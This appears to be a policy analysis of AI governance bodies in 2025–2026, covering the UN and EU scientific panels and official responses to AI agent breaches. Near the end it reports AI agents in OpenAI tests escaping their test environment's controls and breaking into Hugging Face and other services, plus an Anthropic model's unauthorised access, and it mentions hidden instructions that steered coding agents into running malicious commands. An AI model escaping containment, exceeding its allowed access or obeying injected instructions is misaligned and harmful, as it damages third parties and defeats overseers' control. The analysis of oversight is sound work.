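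By June 2025 the two camps agreed on many points. Bommasani and colleagues wrote in the California report that evidence includes predictions and simulations as well as harms that have already happened. They pointed out that nobody needs to watch a nuclear weapon explode to know that it would do terrible damage. They recommended "evidence-generating" policies that closely resemble Casper's process rules: published safety practices, access for outside evaluators, whistleblower protections and incident reports. They cited a 2024 index in which major developers averaged only 31% for openness about how they reduced risks and 15% for openness about their models' effects on society.

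They still disagreed about using computing power as a threshold. Bommasani and colleagues would use it only as a first filter, because it is a poor guide to how people will use a model. Casper and colleagues accepted it for process rules, since the worst outcome is that some companies do unnecessary paperwork. Both positions are reasonable, and SB 53's definition of a frontier model, which is based on computing power, is easier to defend in a disclosure law than it would be in a ban.

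The harder disagreement is over rules that would keep a model off the market. Casper and colleagues accept that weak evidence can justify waiting in such cases, but they don't think it always should. Neither group specifies what test result or probability of harm would be enough to block a release. California's incident reports may eventually help answer that question, but the state doesn't have to produce its first annual summary until 2027, and the summary won't name the companies involved.

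## 2025 to 2026: the United Nations scientific panel on AI

The United Nations General Assembly created its scientific panel on AI in 2025 so that every government could have the same scientific assessment at the same time. California's governor had picked three well-known scholars and received their final report in under nine months, but few governments could do the same. The panel's preliminary report cites UN trade researchers who found that 118 countries, mostly in the global South, take no part in the main discussions on AI governance, and that fewer than a third of developing countries have a national AI strategy. Before the panel was created, countries argued for months about how much say governments should have over the scientists.

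### The argument over government influence

In July 2024 the Carnegie Endowment and Oxford's AI Governance Initiative held a workshop on how the world should assess AI's risks. Pouget, Dennis and colleagues (2024) drew on it in *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI’s Risks* to argue that no single body could assess those risks well. A report that covers every country's concerns takes longer to write and gives governments more to disagree about. A report that relies on peer-reviewed research misses the newest evidence, much of which companies keep private. Officials are more likely to accept a text they helped to write, but they may also weaken it.

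They therefore proposed two reports. The UN would produce one on the climate panel's model, with close government involvement, a broad range of subjects and a cycle of several years. A separate body of independent scientists would report every year on the risks of advanced AI, much as the International AI Safety Report does. They advised the UN against a report led only by scientists, because it might dilute the discussion of risk and still fail to win governments' support.

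The first UN draft, from March 2025, proposed a group of 40 people elected by the General Assembly and a group of 20 experts appointed by the Secretary-General. Morse, Trager and Lall (2025), in *AIGI Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI*, suggested replacing the 40 people with a council of 40 countries. The council would approve the experts and could change the report's wording by a two-thirds vote, or 27 countries. Any country on the council could add a dissenting footnote. The 15 to 20 experts could not have current ties to industry or government, though companies would get their own advisory group.

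A two-thirds majority is easier to reach at the UN than it may sound, because the Group of 77, a negotiating bloc of 134 developing countries, makes up 69% of the 193 members. With the same share of the council, it would have had 28 seats, one more than it needed to rewrite a finding. This might never have happened, since the bloc's members disagree on many issues and Morse and colleagues wanted seats for each region and for the leading AI countries. Even so, richer countries were understandably nervous.

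Tony Oweke, who negotiated for that bloc, describes the split in his article for the Council on Foreign Relations. Developing countries wanted governments to have a bigger part in nominating experts and a loose link to the panel for giving administrative guidance. The global North "fervently opposed" any channel for government influence, and it mostly got its way. Almost everyone agreed that big technology companies should have no undue influence either.

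| | Carnegie workshop's idea for the UN | Oxford's proposal | What the UN created |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who takes part | Scientists and governments together | 40 countries and 15–20 experts | 40 experts |
| Governments' power over the text | Approve the summary, as with the climate panel | Amend it by a two-thirds vote | None |
| Timing | Every few years | Every year, with half-yearly working-group reports | Every year, with short briefs in between |
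| Experts with company jobs | No rule proposed | Barred from the main committee | Allowed if they disclose their interests |

The result is close to the design that Pouget and colleagues advised against, a broad, expert-led annual UN report. The International AI Safety Report has also continued, so there are two reports after all. But Bengio leads the safety report and co-chairs the UN panel, so governments get less of a second opinion than two reports would suggest.

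### What resolution 79/325 created

On 26 August 2025, the UN General Assembly adopted resolution 79/325, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning*, by consensus. The resolution set up the panel and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a forum for all member states. The panel's 40 members serve three-year terms in a personal capacity and promise not to take instructions from any government. They elect two co-chairs, one from a developed country and one from a developing country, according to Global Solutions Initiative's *How to make the UN’s AI Modalities Resolution count*.

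The panel must publish an annual report that is relevant to policy without telling governments what to do. It can also issue thematic briefs, which are short papers on urgent matters. Oweke notes that these get less scientific scrutiny than the annual report. The first brief came out in September 2026 and covered that summer's AI agent breaches (Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026*, 2026). The panel can also update the General Assembly in person up to twice a year.

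The panel cannot cover military AI. This excludes autonomous weapons and, as the panel interprets the limit, any malicious use of chemistry or biology that concerns the military, so defence ministries will need another source of advice on these subjects.

An open call from 25 September to 31 October 2025 drew more than 2,600 applications from over 140 countries for the panel's 40 seats, according to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *FAQ*. Three UN bodies reviewed the applications: the telecommunications agency, the cultural agency UNESCO, and the Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies. They looked for outstanding expertise, a mix of disciplines, and a balance of regions and sexes, and gave "due consideration" to government nominees. No more than two members could share a nationality. Secretary-General António Guterres then sent the General Assembly a list of 40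 names, one for each seat.

According to the United Nations, the Assembly approved the list in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2. The United States and Paraguay voted against it, and Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. The other 72 member states recorded no vote. Uruguay, speaking for the Group of 77 and China, regretted that anyone had called for a vote.

According to the Inquirer, the American delegate said Washington would not "cede authority over AI to international bodies" that authoritarian regimes might influence, and complained of the "nontransparent way" the UN had chosen the panel. The first objection is weak, because the panel has no authority over anyone and can't set rules. The second is fairer. The UN has published its selection criteria, but its public account doesn't explain how the reviewers narrowed 2,600 applicants to 40.

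American institutions are well represented on the panel despite the American vote. The panel has two US nationals, Vipin Kumar and Martha Palmer, and two Chinese nationals, but the limit applies to nationality, not to employers. According to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Panel Members*, at least ten of the 40 members hold posts at American universities or technology companies, including a Latvian and a Senegalese researcher at Princeton and an Iranian at Carnegie Mellon.

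### From the first meeting to Geneva

The panel first met on 3 March 2026 and elected two co-chairs: Bengio, from Canada, and Maria Ressa, a journalist from the Philippines who won the Nobel Peace Prize in 2021. Members met in Madrid in April and held more than 60 meetings online. They published their preliminary report on 1 July, 120 days after the first meeting. Setting up the panel had taken longer, with 189 days between the resolution and that meeting.

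The climate panel's two rounds of outside review alone usually take about 112 days. The UN panel describes no outside review of its preliminary report, which it presents as a basis for consulting external experts afterwards. That is a reasonable choice in a fast-moving field, but it let some errors through. For example, the panel describes a "1,000% surge" in the number of security flaws that Mozilla fixed each month in its Firefox browser, but a rise from 20 or 30 to 423 is an increase of 1,300% to 2,000%.

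A second slip could matter more to a finance ministry. The main text gives 1.2% a year as AI's forecast contribution to American productivity growth by 2030, but a footnote appears to give 1.2% as total productivity growth from all causes. An official who used the main text's figure in a budget forecast could badly overestimate AI's contribution.

UN staff were more involved than governments had intended. Oweke recalls that member states wanted the UN to provide only administrative and logistical help, and didn't want its Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies to run the secretariat. That office now coordinates the secretariat. Three people from the UN's university helped edit and draft the report, and nine officials from UN agencies and departments served as rapporteurs. The panel's 40 members have full-time jobs and could hardly have written the report in four months without this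 help. The drafting staff answer to the panel on content, and the UN can't review or veto the findings.

Guterres introduced the report at a briefing in New York, which both co-chairs joined by video, according to the United Nations transcript. Delegates had five days to read it before the first Global Dialogue opened in Geneva on 6 July. The panel's web page for the *Preliminary Report* has the executive summary in all six official UN languages but the full text only in English and French.

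The two-day dialogue brought governments together with companies, academics and civil society. It has no power to make or enforce rules, so no particular decision depended on the panel's findings. The Global Partnership on AI had the same problem. The panel has promised to consider what governments say at these meetings and to accept new tasks from them. Governments can't edit the panel's text, but they may influence what it studies. The next dialogue is in New York in May 2027, with a new annual report to inform it.

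### What the panel found

In one of its main findings, the panel calls AI agents a "step change" for governance. Most oversight assumes that a person can check an AI's output before it takes effect. An agent may take dozens of actions before anyone checks, using tools and sometimes directing other agents. The panel therefore wants testers to examine the whole system in use, including the tools, the surroundings and the users, because testing the model alone can miss the danger. In one study, attackers hid instructions in documents or code read by widely used coding agents, which then ran malicious commands in up to 84% of attempts.

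Adding a human reviewer doesn't necessarily fix this. The panel suggests assigning people to tasks that involve high uncertainty or ethical judgement, or whose results can't be checked automatically. A law that simply requires a human in the loop may achieve very little because, as the panel warns, nobody has yet turned "human oversight" into a requirement that an inspector could measure.

The panel also found that AI serves most of the world's languages badly. People speak more than 7,000 languages, and over 1,000 of these already have the data and digital foundations for proper inclusion in AI systems. Machine translation into Tigrinya, which has 7 to 9 million speakers in Eritrea and northern Ethiopia, has turned "smallpox" into "syphilis" and "intravenous antibiotics" into "intravenous insecticides". Models also produce unsafe answers more readily in poorly served languages than in English.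 The network of testing institutes had also seen safeguards vary by language, but the panel explains the consequences for countries that depend on imported models. For example, a scam in East Africa might use a local language and a mobile payment service that testers in London or Washington had not thought to include.

The panel's remedies are less convincing. It suggests that countries pool their resources and that the global fund Guterres has proposed might help. Tech Policy Press' *UN Scientific Panel Warns of AI Concentration But UN’s Vision Entrenches It* objects that a country can build its own data centres and still rely on American chips, cloud services and models, so the extra computers would not necessarily give it more control.

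Earlier international assessments concentrated on risk, while this one gives equal attention to benefits and the conditions under which they appear. It describes an experiment with nearly a thousand secondary school students in Türkiye. Students who practised maths with an ordinary chatbot did 48% better during practice than students without AI, and those with an AI tutor that gave hints did 127% better. In a later test, students who had relied on the ordinary chatbot underperformed, while the tutor's design reduced the harm. The finding gives education ministers a reason to ask how a product teaches before buying it for every school.

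The evidence on jobs is harder to use. In the United States, employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI has fallen by roughly 15% relative to others, but Danish data show almost no effect on employment, hours or wages. The panel interprets this difference as a sign that institutions matter. That may well be right, but the two studies used different data and methods, which could explain part of the difference.

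The panel draws heavily on the 2026 International AI Safety Report for its coverage of the most advanced systems. Of the subjects that report dropped, the panel covers bias and privacy at some length. It discusses the environment in a few short passages and may cover it in a future brief. It mentions copyright only in passing, so neither report provides an assessment of copyright.

### How sure the panel is

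Unlike the climate panel, the UN's AI panel uses ordinary words such as "may", "likely" and "soon" without a fixed scale to define them. In July it wrote that AI agents would "soon" complete tasks that take programmers days or weeks if the trend continued. By November the best models had reached tasks of about a working week on METR's measure. The panel was right, but a minister reading it in July couldn't have known whether "soon" meant months or years.

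The lack of a confidence scale also lets the same claim appear at two different strengths. In one chapter, the panel says there are "documented cases" of deepfakes heavily influencing elections. In a later chapter, it describes several real cases but adds that some experts dispute whether AI interfered in them. It also notes that the role of online amplification in Romania's annulled presidential election is still disputed. The cautious version is better supported. If the panel had been required to give a confidence level for each statement, it would probably have noticed the conflict.

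The panel is more careful in its closing chapter, which names seven areas where it can't yet draw confident conclusions. One is whether AI's help with individual tasks will lead to economy-wide growth. Forecasts range from less than 1% extra productivity over ten years to a roughly tenfold rise in output if machines take over nearly all work. Another is biological and chemical misuse. The panel says AI is lowering the expertise such attacks need, but that the true extent of the risk is "poorly understood". This list may be the most useful part of the report for research funders.

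### Whether the panel is independent

Oweke doubts that the panel can stay free of industry influence, because four members have their main jobs at large American technology companies. They are Girmaw Abebe Tadesse of Microsoft, Joëlle Barral of Google DeepMind, Maximilian Nickel of Meta and Silvio Savarese of Salesforce. None of the panel's 40 members works for OpenAI or Anthropic.

These four can't dictate the text to the panel's 36 other members, and they know things about building AI that academics may not. But they help write the assessment, and three of them work for companies that build leading general-purpose models. It seems better to let such companies review the text but not write it, as the International AI Safety Report does.

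Some panel members also have close ties to governments. Andrei Neznamov is a managing director at Sberbank, which the Russian state controls, and chairs Russia's AI ethics commission. Yutaka Matsuo, a Tokyo professor, chairs the Japanese government's expert committee on AI strategy. They serve on the panel in a personal capacity, so they don't speak for those institutions, but they still face the pressure of working with them.

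Members must disclose any financial, professional or personal interest that could cause a conflict. A week after the panel published its preliminary report, Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) pointed out in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* that the public couldn't see these declarations. The panel's report named its donors (Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, which is rooted in technology wealth) but not the amounts or conditions of their donations. Tucker and colleagues stressed that this was not evidence of capture. They wanted the panel to follow the European Medicines Agency, which puts its experts' declarations in a searchable database.

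The critics disclosed their own connections. Dignum had served on the UN advisory body that recommended creating the panel, and Tech Policy Press, which published the article, has received money from the Omidyar Network. Such connections are common in AI policy, which is a good reason to publish declarations of interest.

Conflicts of interest came up again in September, when Ahmed (2026) reported in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties* that the panel had close ties to donors who had financed the AI companies it assesses. A shared donor doesn't prove that anyone changed a finding, but readers could have judged such ties for themselves if the panel had published its members' interests in July.

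The panel's working rules are a bigger weakness, and governments are responsible for it. At the climate panel, all member states meet to decide how authors handle conflicts of interest and approve reports. Oweke writes that the countries negotiating resolution 79/325 couldn't agree on detailed principles, so they passed a vague text that didn't say how the panel should get its rules. This probably helped the panel work quickly, but it also means outsiders don't know how many members must agree before a finding counts as a "broad consensus", or what happens to a view that only five of them hold.

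Tucker and colleagues asked the panel to publish its method, keep records of its discussions, show where members disagree and say how strong the evidence is for each position. They also proposed a standing committee on conflicts of interest, with rules on when a member must step aside, and pooled funding so that no donor's money pays for a particular report. Showing disagreements should be the first priority, because the panel's mandate already requires it to document them and ministers would learn more from a clear account of a split among 40 experts than from wording they could all accept.

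They are only partly right to accuse the panel of warning against developers' tests of their own models and then relying on such evidence itself. The panel takes most of its account of Claude Mythos Preview from Anthropic, but its figure for how fast the length of tasks AI can complete is doubling originally comes from METR, a non-profit. Independent evidence on frontier models is scarce, and the panel would have little to report if it refused to use the companies' results. It could at least mark the results that come from developers, as the International AI Safety Report does with an asterisk.

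### A definition without people

The panel defines AI as machine systems that "perceive, learn and act". Salvaggio (2026), in *How the UN’s Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, compares this definition with earlier official ones and argues that it makes AI sound as if it came from nowhere.

| Definition | Wording on goals and design | Where people appear |
|---|---|---|
| OECD, 2019 | "Human-defined objectives"; systems are "designed to operate" with some autonomy | They set the goals and design the system |
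| OECD, 2023 | "Explicit or implicit objectives" | Nowhere |
| EU AI Act, 2024 | The same objectives, but "designed to operate" returns | Implied, as designers |
| UN panel, 2026 | No mention of objectives or design | Nowhere |

Salvaggio fears that government policies will have this blind spot too. He blames the influence of Bengio, who warns about AI that acts in ways its designers don't expect. Salvaggio says these warnings draw attention to the system and away from the company that built it, and help the industry by making its products seem powerful.

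The blame seems misplaced, since Salvaggio's own comparison shows that the OECD dropped "human-defined" in 2023, before the panel existed. The panel also holds people responsible in many other parts of the report. In a passage he quotes with approval, it says that design and deployment decisions are the main drivers of harm. It also writes that AI persuasion is "engineered, not inevitable" and that teaching the public about AI is no substitute for developers' responsibility.

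His worry about copying is more convincing. A government with no AI specialists might well borrow the UN's definition, much as the EU followed the OECD's. That definition covers agents, since the panel added "actions" to the list of things AI produces, but it leaves out the developer, which lawmakers would have to add back themselves.

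## 2025 to 2026: the European Union's scientific panel and its power to raise alerts

The European Union's scientific panel on AI can require the European Commission to respond to its warnings, whereas no government has to respond to a warning from the UN panel. If at least 31 of the EU panel's 60 members vote to send a "qualified alert" about a general-purpose AI model, the Commission must decide whether to use its legal powers to investigate. It can demand the company's documents and access to the model, which British and American testers can only request.

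### Four bodies under one law

The panel works under the EU's AI Act, alongside three other bodies.

| Body | Who belongs to it | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| AI Office | Commission officials | Enforces the rules on general-purpose models |
| Scientific panel | 60 independent experts | Advises the Office and national authorities, and can send alerts |
| AI Board | Representatives of the member states | Coordinates governments and advises the Commission |
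| Advisory Forum | Companies, academics, civil society groups, EU agencies and standards bodies | Gives the Commission and the Board general advice |

Only the AI Office can act against the developer of a general-purpose model. The Office is part of the Commission, the EU's executive, and the Act treats the two as the same legal body. The Office must inform the Board before following up an alert and consult the Board before testing a model, but the Board has no veto.

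Members of the forum represent interested parties, including start-ups, according to the European Commission's *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026). The Commission's *The AI Act Advisory Forum holds its second meeting* reports that in November the forum elected one chair for its commercial members and another for the rest. Keeping the forum separate from the scientific panel is sensible, because companies can put their case to the Commission without voting on an alert about their own products.

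National authorities, which oversee most other AI products, can also ask the panel's experts for help under Article 69 of the Act. The AI Office decides within two weeks whether a request is justified. This may be the panel's most useful service for a small country with no AI specialists, though all 27 member states would share the same 60 experts.

### Who can join

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) limits the scientific panel to 60 members, who serve renewable two-year terms. The Commission chooses them from people who answer an open call. It looked for knowledge of model testing, cyberattacks, misuse, companies' own security and measuring computing power, among other subjects.

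Each EU country, along with Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway, should have between one and three members on the panel if suitable people apply. Citizens of those 30 countries must fill at least four-fifths of the seats. When two candidates are equally qualified, the Commission must prefer the one whose sex is less represented.

According to the European Commission's list, the panel has members from every EU country but none from Liechtenstein. Eleven members come from outside the 30 countries of the European Economic Area, one fewer than the maximum, including two Americans, two Britons and a Chinese citizen. One of the two Canadians is Yoshua Bengio, who is also involved in the International AI Safety Report and the UN panel, so the EU panel isn't fully independent of either.

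Panel members can't work for any company that provides AI systems or models, or have contracts with these companies that could affect their independence. The EU is much stricter here than the UN, whose panel has four members from large technology companies. But the EU's rule applies only during a member's term, and at least two members, Miles Brundage and Jacob Hilton, used to work at OpenAI. The wording on contracts also leaves room for judgement, which is probably necessary because some of the best independent testers do paid work for developers.

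The Commission publishes the members' declarations of interest, as critics wanted the UN panel to do. Members promise to take no instructions from anyone, according to *Article 68* on artificialintelligenceact.eu.

The panel is less independent of the Commission. The Commission picks the members, formally appoints the chair they recommend, and can dismiss a member who breaks the independence rules. It also provides the secretariat, which must agree to the panel's rules of procedure. A member who hopes for a second term may hesitate to embarrass the officials who decide on it. But members can start work on an alert at any time without the Commission's permission.

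Experts would apparently work unpaid on alerts that the panel starts itself, because the regulation provides for paying them for tasks that the AI Office requests but not for these alerts. This seems a false economy, since the panel's own alerts are the most likely to concern something the Office has missed.

### What an alert needs

According to the European Commission's *Article 90*, to raise an alert the panel must have "reason to suspect" that a general-purpose model poses a "concrete identifiable risk at Union level" or that it meets the conditions for classification as a model with systemic risk.

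The first ground requires only suspicion, which suits a body meant to give early warning, but the suspicion must concern a particular model and a particular risk. The British institute's November letter to Andy Burnham, about AI speeding up its own development, would probably not have qualified because it described a trend across the industry.

Under the second ground, the panel can challenge how the EU has classified a model. The Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities, and therefore systemic risk, if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold. The Commission can also classify a model trained with less computation this way if its abilities or reach are equivalent. Developers of models classified as having systemic risk must assess and reduce the models' risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's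 *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026).

Such an alert could reveal that a company had understated its computing power, or draw attention to a small model with unusual abilities. Three non-profits complained in an open letter that the Act's most demanding duties depend on what companies declare about themselves (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). The panel offers a partial check on those declarations.

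The alert can be short. It has to name a contact at the company, describe the facts and give the panel's reasons. It should also include anything else the panel considers relevant, such as evidence members have gathered themselves. The Act doesn't require a test result or a probability.

Winning the vote is harder because the regulation requires a majority of all members, so not voting has the same effect as voting no. If only 45 members took part, 69% of them would have to support the alert.

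Members may also struggle to get evidence. The panel can't demand documents from a company, but it can ask the AI Office to do so if a third of the members agree. The Office then has two weeks to decide whether the request is necessary and proportionate, taking trade secrets into account. If the company hands over the documents, only the panel's rapporteur (the member leading the task) and up to two contributors may read them, so the other 57 members would have to rely partly on what those readers report when they vote.

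It's also unclear whether the panel could send an alert about a model that a company is still testing. The Act generally exempts testing before release, according to a New York Times report summarised in Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (2026). Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raised the same doubt about models that escape from a test. If the exemption applies, the panel would have to wait until release to warn about some dangers that British testers try to find beforehand.

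### One alert from start to finish

Suppose some members see credible evidence that a popular model can write malware that spreads by itself. The company has already released the model in the EU, and the Commission classes it as a systemic risk. The table shows an alert's progress from the first draft to the end of testing. The limits come from the Act and its two implementing regulations, but the working times are invented.

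| Step | Limit in law | Assumed time | Ends on day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members draft the alert | None | 14 days | 14 |
| The panel votes to send it | None | 7 days | 21 |
| The AI Office reads it and asks for more information | Within its two weeks | 10 days | 31 |
| The panel replies | None | 7 days | 38 |
| The AI Office decides whether to act | Two weeks from the complete alert | 14 days | 52 |
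| The Office informs the Board, and the company supplies documents | Commission sets the company's deadline | 14 days | 66 |
| The Office consults the Board, and the company gives access to the model | None for the Board; Commission sets the company's deadline | 14 days | 80 |
| Experts test the model | None | 28 days | 108 |

At METR's latest rate, the length of tasks that the best AI systems can finish would double in almost exactly this time. Britain's institute took only eight days for Mythos Preview, but it already had access to the model.

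If the AI Office asks for more information, the alert no longer counts as complete, and the two-week limit starts only when the panel has answered. One request is reasonable, since officials should know what they are investigating, but the regulation doesn't limit the number of requests, so the Office could stall an alert indefinitely.

The Office could save time by skipping the documents and going straight to testing. The European Commission's *Article 92* allows the Office to evaluate a model with systemic risk, "in particular" after an alert about a concrete danger. That would shorten the example to 94 days. Consulting the Board shouldn't add much time if officials do it in writing. Waiting for a meeting could take months, because the Board met on 18 November 2026 and didn't expect to meet again until early March.

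If the Office wants documents, the European Commission's *Article 91* lets it set the company's deadline case by case. It may first hold a "structured dialogue" with the company, and that dialogue has no time limit either. Companies that supply false or incomplete information risk a fine.

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lets the Commission ask for a model's weights, its source code and the same level of access for testers as the developer's own employees have. The Commission can also make the developer switch off any logging that would reveal what the testers are doing, which would stop the developer from learning the test questions.

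If the tests confirm the danger, the Commission can ask the company to reduce the risk, or to restrict or withdraw the model. It can also fine the company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover. Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send the company its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a reply. The law sets no deadline for closing the case.

In an emergency, the Commission can order interim measures, including keeping a model off the market, before it formally opens a case. This requires both an urgent risk of serious damage and initial evidence that the company has broken the Act. The Commission therefore couldn't use this power against a dangerous model if the company appeared to have followed every rule.

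### Whether the Commission can ignore an alert

The AI Office has to evaluate each alert, but it doesn't have to investigate the model. Article 90 says the Commission "may" use its powers, and the regulation requires the Office to close the alert if it decides against doing so. A recital, one of the explanatory statements at the start of the Act, uses stronger wording, describing alerts that "trigger follow-ups, such as investigations", as reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 163*. Recitals help courts interpret a law but don't create duties, so the panel probably couldn't insist on an investigation.

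Officials should have some discretion, because thirty-one experts could be mistaken, and an investigation takes up staff time and can damage a company's reputation. The weakness is that the regulation doesn't require the Office to give reasons when it closes an alert, although it does when the Office refuses the panel's request for documents.

The public might not hear about an alert. The secretariat must publish the panel's opinions and recommendations unless they contain confidential material, but the regulation doesn't specify whether an alert counts as an opinion or recommendation. Publishing an alert immediately could help attackers if it described an unrepaired weakness. The Commission could publish a short notice later with the model's name, the date and the outcome.

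### Almost two years from law to panel

The EU adopted the AI Act on 13 June 2024, and it entered into force that August. The Commission appointed the scientific panel 718 days after adoption.

| Step | Date | Days since previous step |
|---|---|---|
| EU adopts the AI Act | 13 June 2024 | – |
| Commission adopts the panel's rules | 7 March 2025 | 267 |
| Call for experts opens | 16 June 2025 | 101 |
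| Call closes | 14 September 2025 | 90 |
| Commission appoints the panel | 1 June 2026 | 260 |
| Commission's enforcement powers begin | 2 August 2026 | 62 |
| Panel's second regular meeting | 23 November 2026 | 113 |

Part of the delay came from the legal process. The Act left the panel's details to a separate regulation, and the Commission had to put that regulation to a committee of member states and consult the Board on the panel's size. Work still started early, and the Board heard about the panel in September 2024, at its first official meeting after the Act took effect, according to MLex's *EU’s AI Board meeting sheds light on scientific panel*.

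The 260 days between the end of the call and the appointments are harder to justify, and the Commission's announcement doesn't explain them. Officials had to balance 30 nationalities, men and women, and a long list of specialisms, and to check each person for conflicts of interest. But the UN had to strike a similar balance, and it went from the end of its call to an approved list in under four months.

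Lack of urgency is a likely reason for the delay. The Commission couldn't investigate a developer until 2 August 2026, so a panel appointed in June was still in time for the start of enforcement. Politics may also have contributed. The New York Times found that shortages of staff and money, along with fears about competitiveness, had slowed the Act's implementation more generally.

Because of this timetable, the EU didn't yet have the panel when Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026. Earlier appointments would have given the Commission 60 experts to consult that week, but it still couldn't have compelled Anthropic to provide the model. The detailed rules for evaluations entered into force only on 10 August, eight days after the powers they govern, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*.

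The panel's members chose Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, from Ireland, as chair and Nicolas Moës, from Belgium, as vice-chair. They first met in person on 23 November. The European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting* says that members discussed the scope of their initial work on evaluations, cyber risk, manipulation, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers.

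That is a slow start for a panel nearly six months old. The UN panel published its preliminary report within four months of its first meeting, though UN staff helped write it.

After a special meeting on 9 October, the panel influenced enforcement informally by contributing questions to the AI Office's information requests to OpenAI and Anthropic. There is no public record of the panel sending a qualified alert by 25 November 2026, when the Commission published its account of the meeting. An alert would have added little in this case, because the Office was already gathering information. It would matter more if the Office was reluctant to investigate or hadn't noticed the problem.

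### Too few people to act?

On 28 July, shortly before the Commission's powers began, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reported that the AI Office's evaluation unit had 36 staff. The panel had far more members than that. Britain's institute, which does no enforcement, had over 100 technical staff that month.

Eight think tanks and dozens of experts have asked the Commission to raise the number of officials to 160 by 2030, according to AI Founders' *EU AI Act má 36 úředníků* (2026), a Czech report. That would add about 31 people a year. Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament from the same party as Commission president Ursula von der Leyen, complained that the Commission's working methods don't suit a technology that changes so fast, and that enforcement was "not on the level" he wanted.

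On 31 July, the Commission presented a new enforcement team. It was adding 38 people to the AI Office to monitor AI companies, according to ABC News' *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (2026). It also opened a confidential channel for whistleblowers, which could give officials evidence they would otherwise have to find themselves. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, called the start of enforcement "an important step" towards AI that people can trust.

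These figures don't show that the unit has doubled in size. In late September the New York Times still put the AI Office's safety unit at about 40 people. The new staff may not have arrived by then, or may work in other units. The reports of 36, 38 and 40 people may all describe roughly the same team.

Outside experts can do some of the testing. The Commission can appoint panel members as evaluators without another open call, draw on a list of other specialists, or hire contractors. It must consider whether an evaluator has had a contract with any AI provider in the previous 12 months, which is a wider check than the one for panel membership. But most panel members already have academic jobs, and an expert who argued for an alert might not be the best person to test whether the suspicion was right.

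Other work has to stay with officials. They must judge each alert, write information demands that will survive a legal challenge, protect trade secrets and build a case for any fine. A team of 36 could probably handle one alert about one model, but several in the same month would be much harder, especially as the Office also has to oversee all the other general-purpose models on the European market.

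An overloaded Office could easily gain time, because each request it makes for more information postpones its deadline. The critics are therefore probably right that the Office needs more people, although no alert has yet tested whether it could cope.

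## July to December 2026: how expert bodies responded to the AI agent breaches

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. No person directed the individual steps. *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), a summary on the incident-tracking website Bot Mutiny, cites a Euronews report that a recent Anthropic model had also gained "unauthorised access" to three outside organisations that summer. The UN and EU panels both had members by then, so for the first time governments could call on scientific panels as well as testing institutes in an AI emergency.

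### The days before anyone outside could help

Hugging Face made the first public disclosure, on 16 July. In its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company said that autonomous agents had broken in and that it didn't know who was running them or which model they used. It had already reported the intrusion to law enforcement.

OpenAI (2026) published its first account on 21 July. In a later, fuller account, it reported that the agents began getting past the controls on its test environment on 8 July and compromised parts of Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on 19 July and told Hugging Face the next day.

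Two days from detection to publication is quick, but the 11 days before detection did more harm. OpenAI concedes that, in hindsight, some early signals could have prompted it to respond sooner. No scientific panel could have shortened that period, because none could see inside a company's private tests. A reporting deadline wouldn't have helped either, because a company can't report a breach before noticing it.

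The table counts days from OpenAI's disclosure on 21 July. Counting from Hugging Face's notice would add five days to each figure.

| Date (day) | Action | Evidence | Reliance on the companies | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 21 July (0) | OpenAI publishes its first account | Its own early findings | Complete | Updates on 28 and 29 July, and outside reviews |
| 4 August (14) | UK AI Security Institute discloses a separate incident in its own tests | Its own test records | Low | It stops giving agents internet access by default |
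| 26 August (36) | OpenAI publishes a technical report | Internal records, with outside checks on key findings | Complete | A plan to tighten its security and monitoring |
| 21 September (62) | UN panel publishes a thematic brief | Company disclosures, METR's investigation and wider research | Heavy | Its co-chair addresses the Security Council two days later |
| 9 October (80) | EU panel holds a special meeting | Not public | Probably heavy | Members contribute questions for the companies |
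| By 12 October (83) | European Commission questions OpenAI and Anthropic | Documents the companies had volunteered | Heavy, but it can demand more | No published answers by 25 November |
| None known | US testing centre | – | – | No known public report on the breaches |

### What the testers contributed

OpenAI chose its own reviewers. It asked the security company CrowdStrike to check its findings, and asked METR and Redwood Research, a non-profit AI safety laboratory, to assess how the models had behaved. OpenAI said the two non-profits would publish their terms of engagement along with their findings, which would at least let readers judge how much freedom the reviewers had. It named no government institute among the reviewers.

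OpenAI's first account of the Hugging Face breach was incomplete, as early accounts of breaches tend to be. A week after its first post, OpenAI added that the agents had also got into four accounts on four other services during the incident. Hugging Face had by then published a 23-page report, and Fortune (2026) reported that security researchers and executives were pressing OpenAI hard to disclose more. The technical report came four weeks later. An expert body that had issued findings in July would have had to revise them.

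Britain's AI Security Institute had given some warning beforehand. In its first account of the incident, OpenAI cited the institute's tests as evidence that models such as GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two involved, could sustain long, multi-step cyber operations. OpenAI concluded from the incident that these abilities carry over to real systems. The institute had therefore judged the danger from the model fairly well, but there is no public sign that it, or anyone else outside OpenAI, had checked whether the company's test environment could contain such a model.

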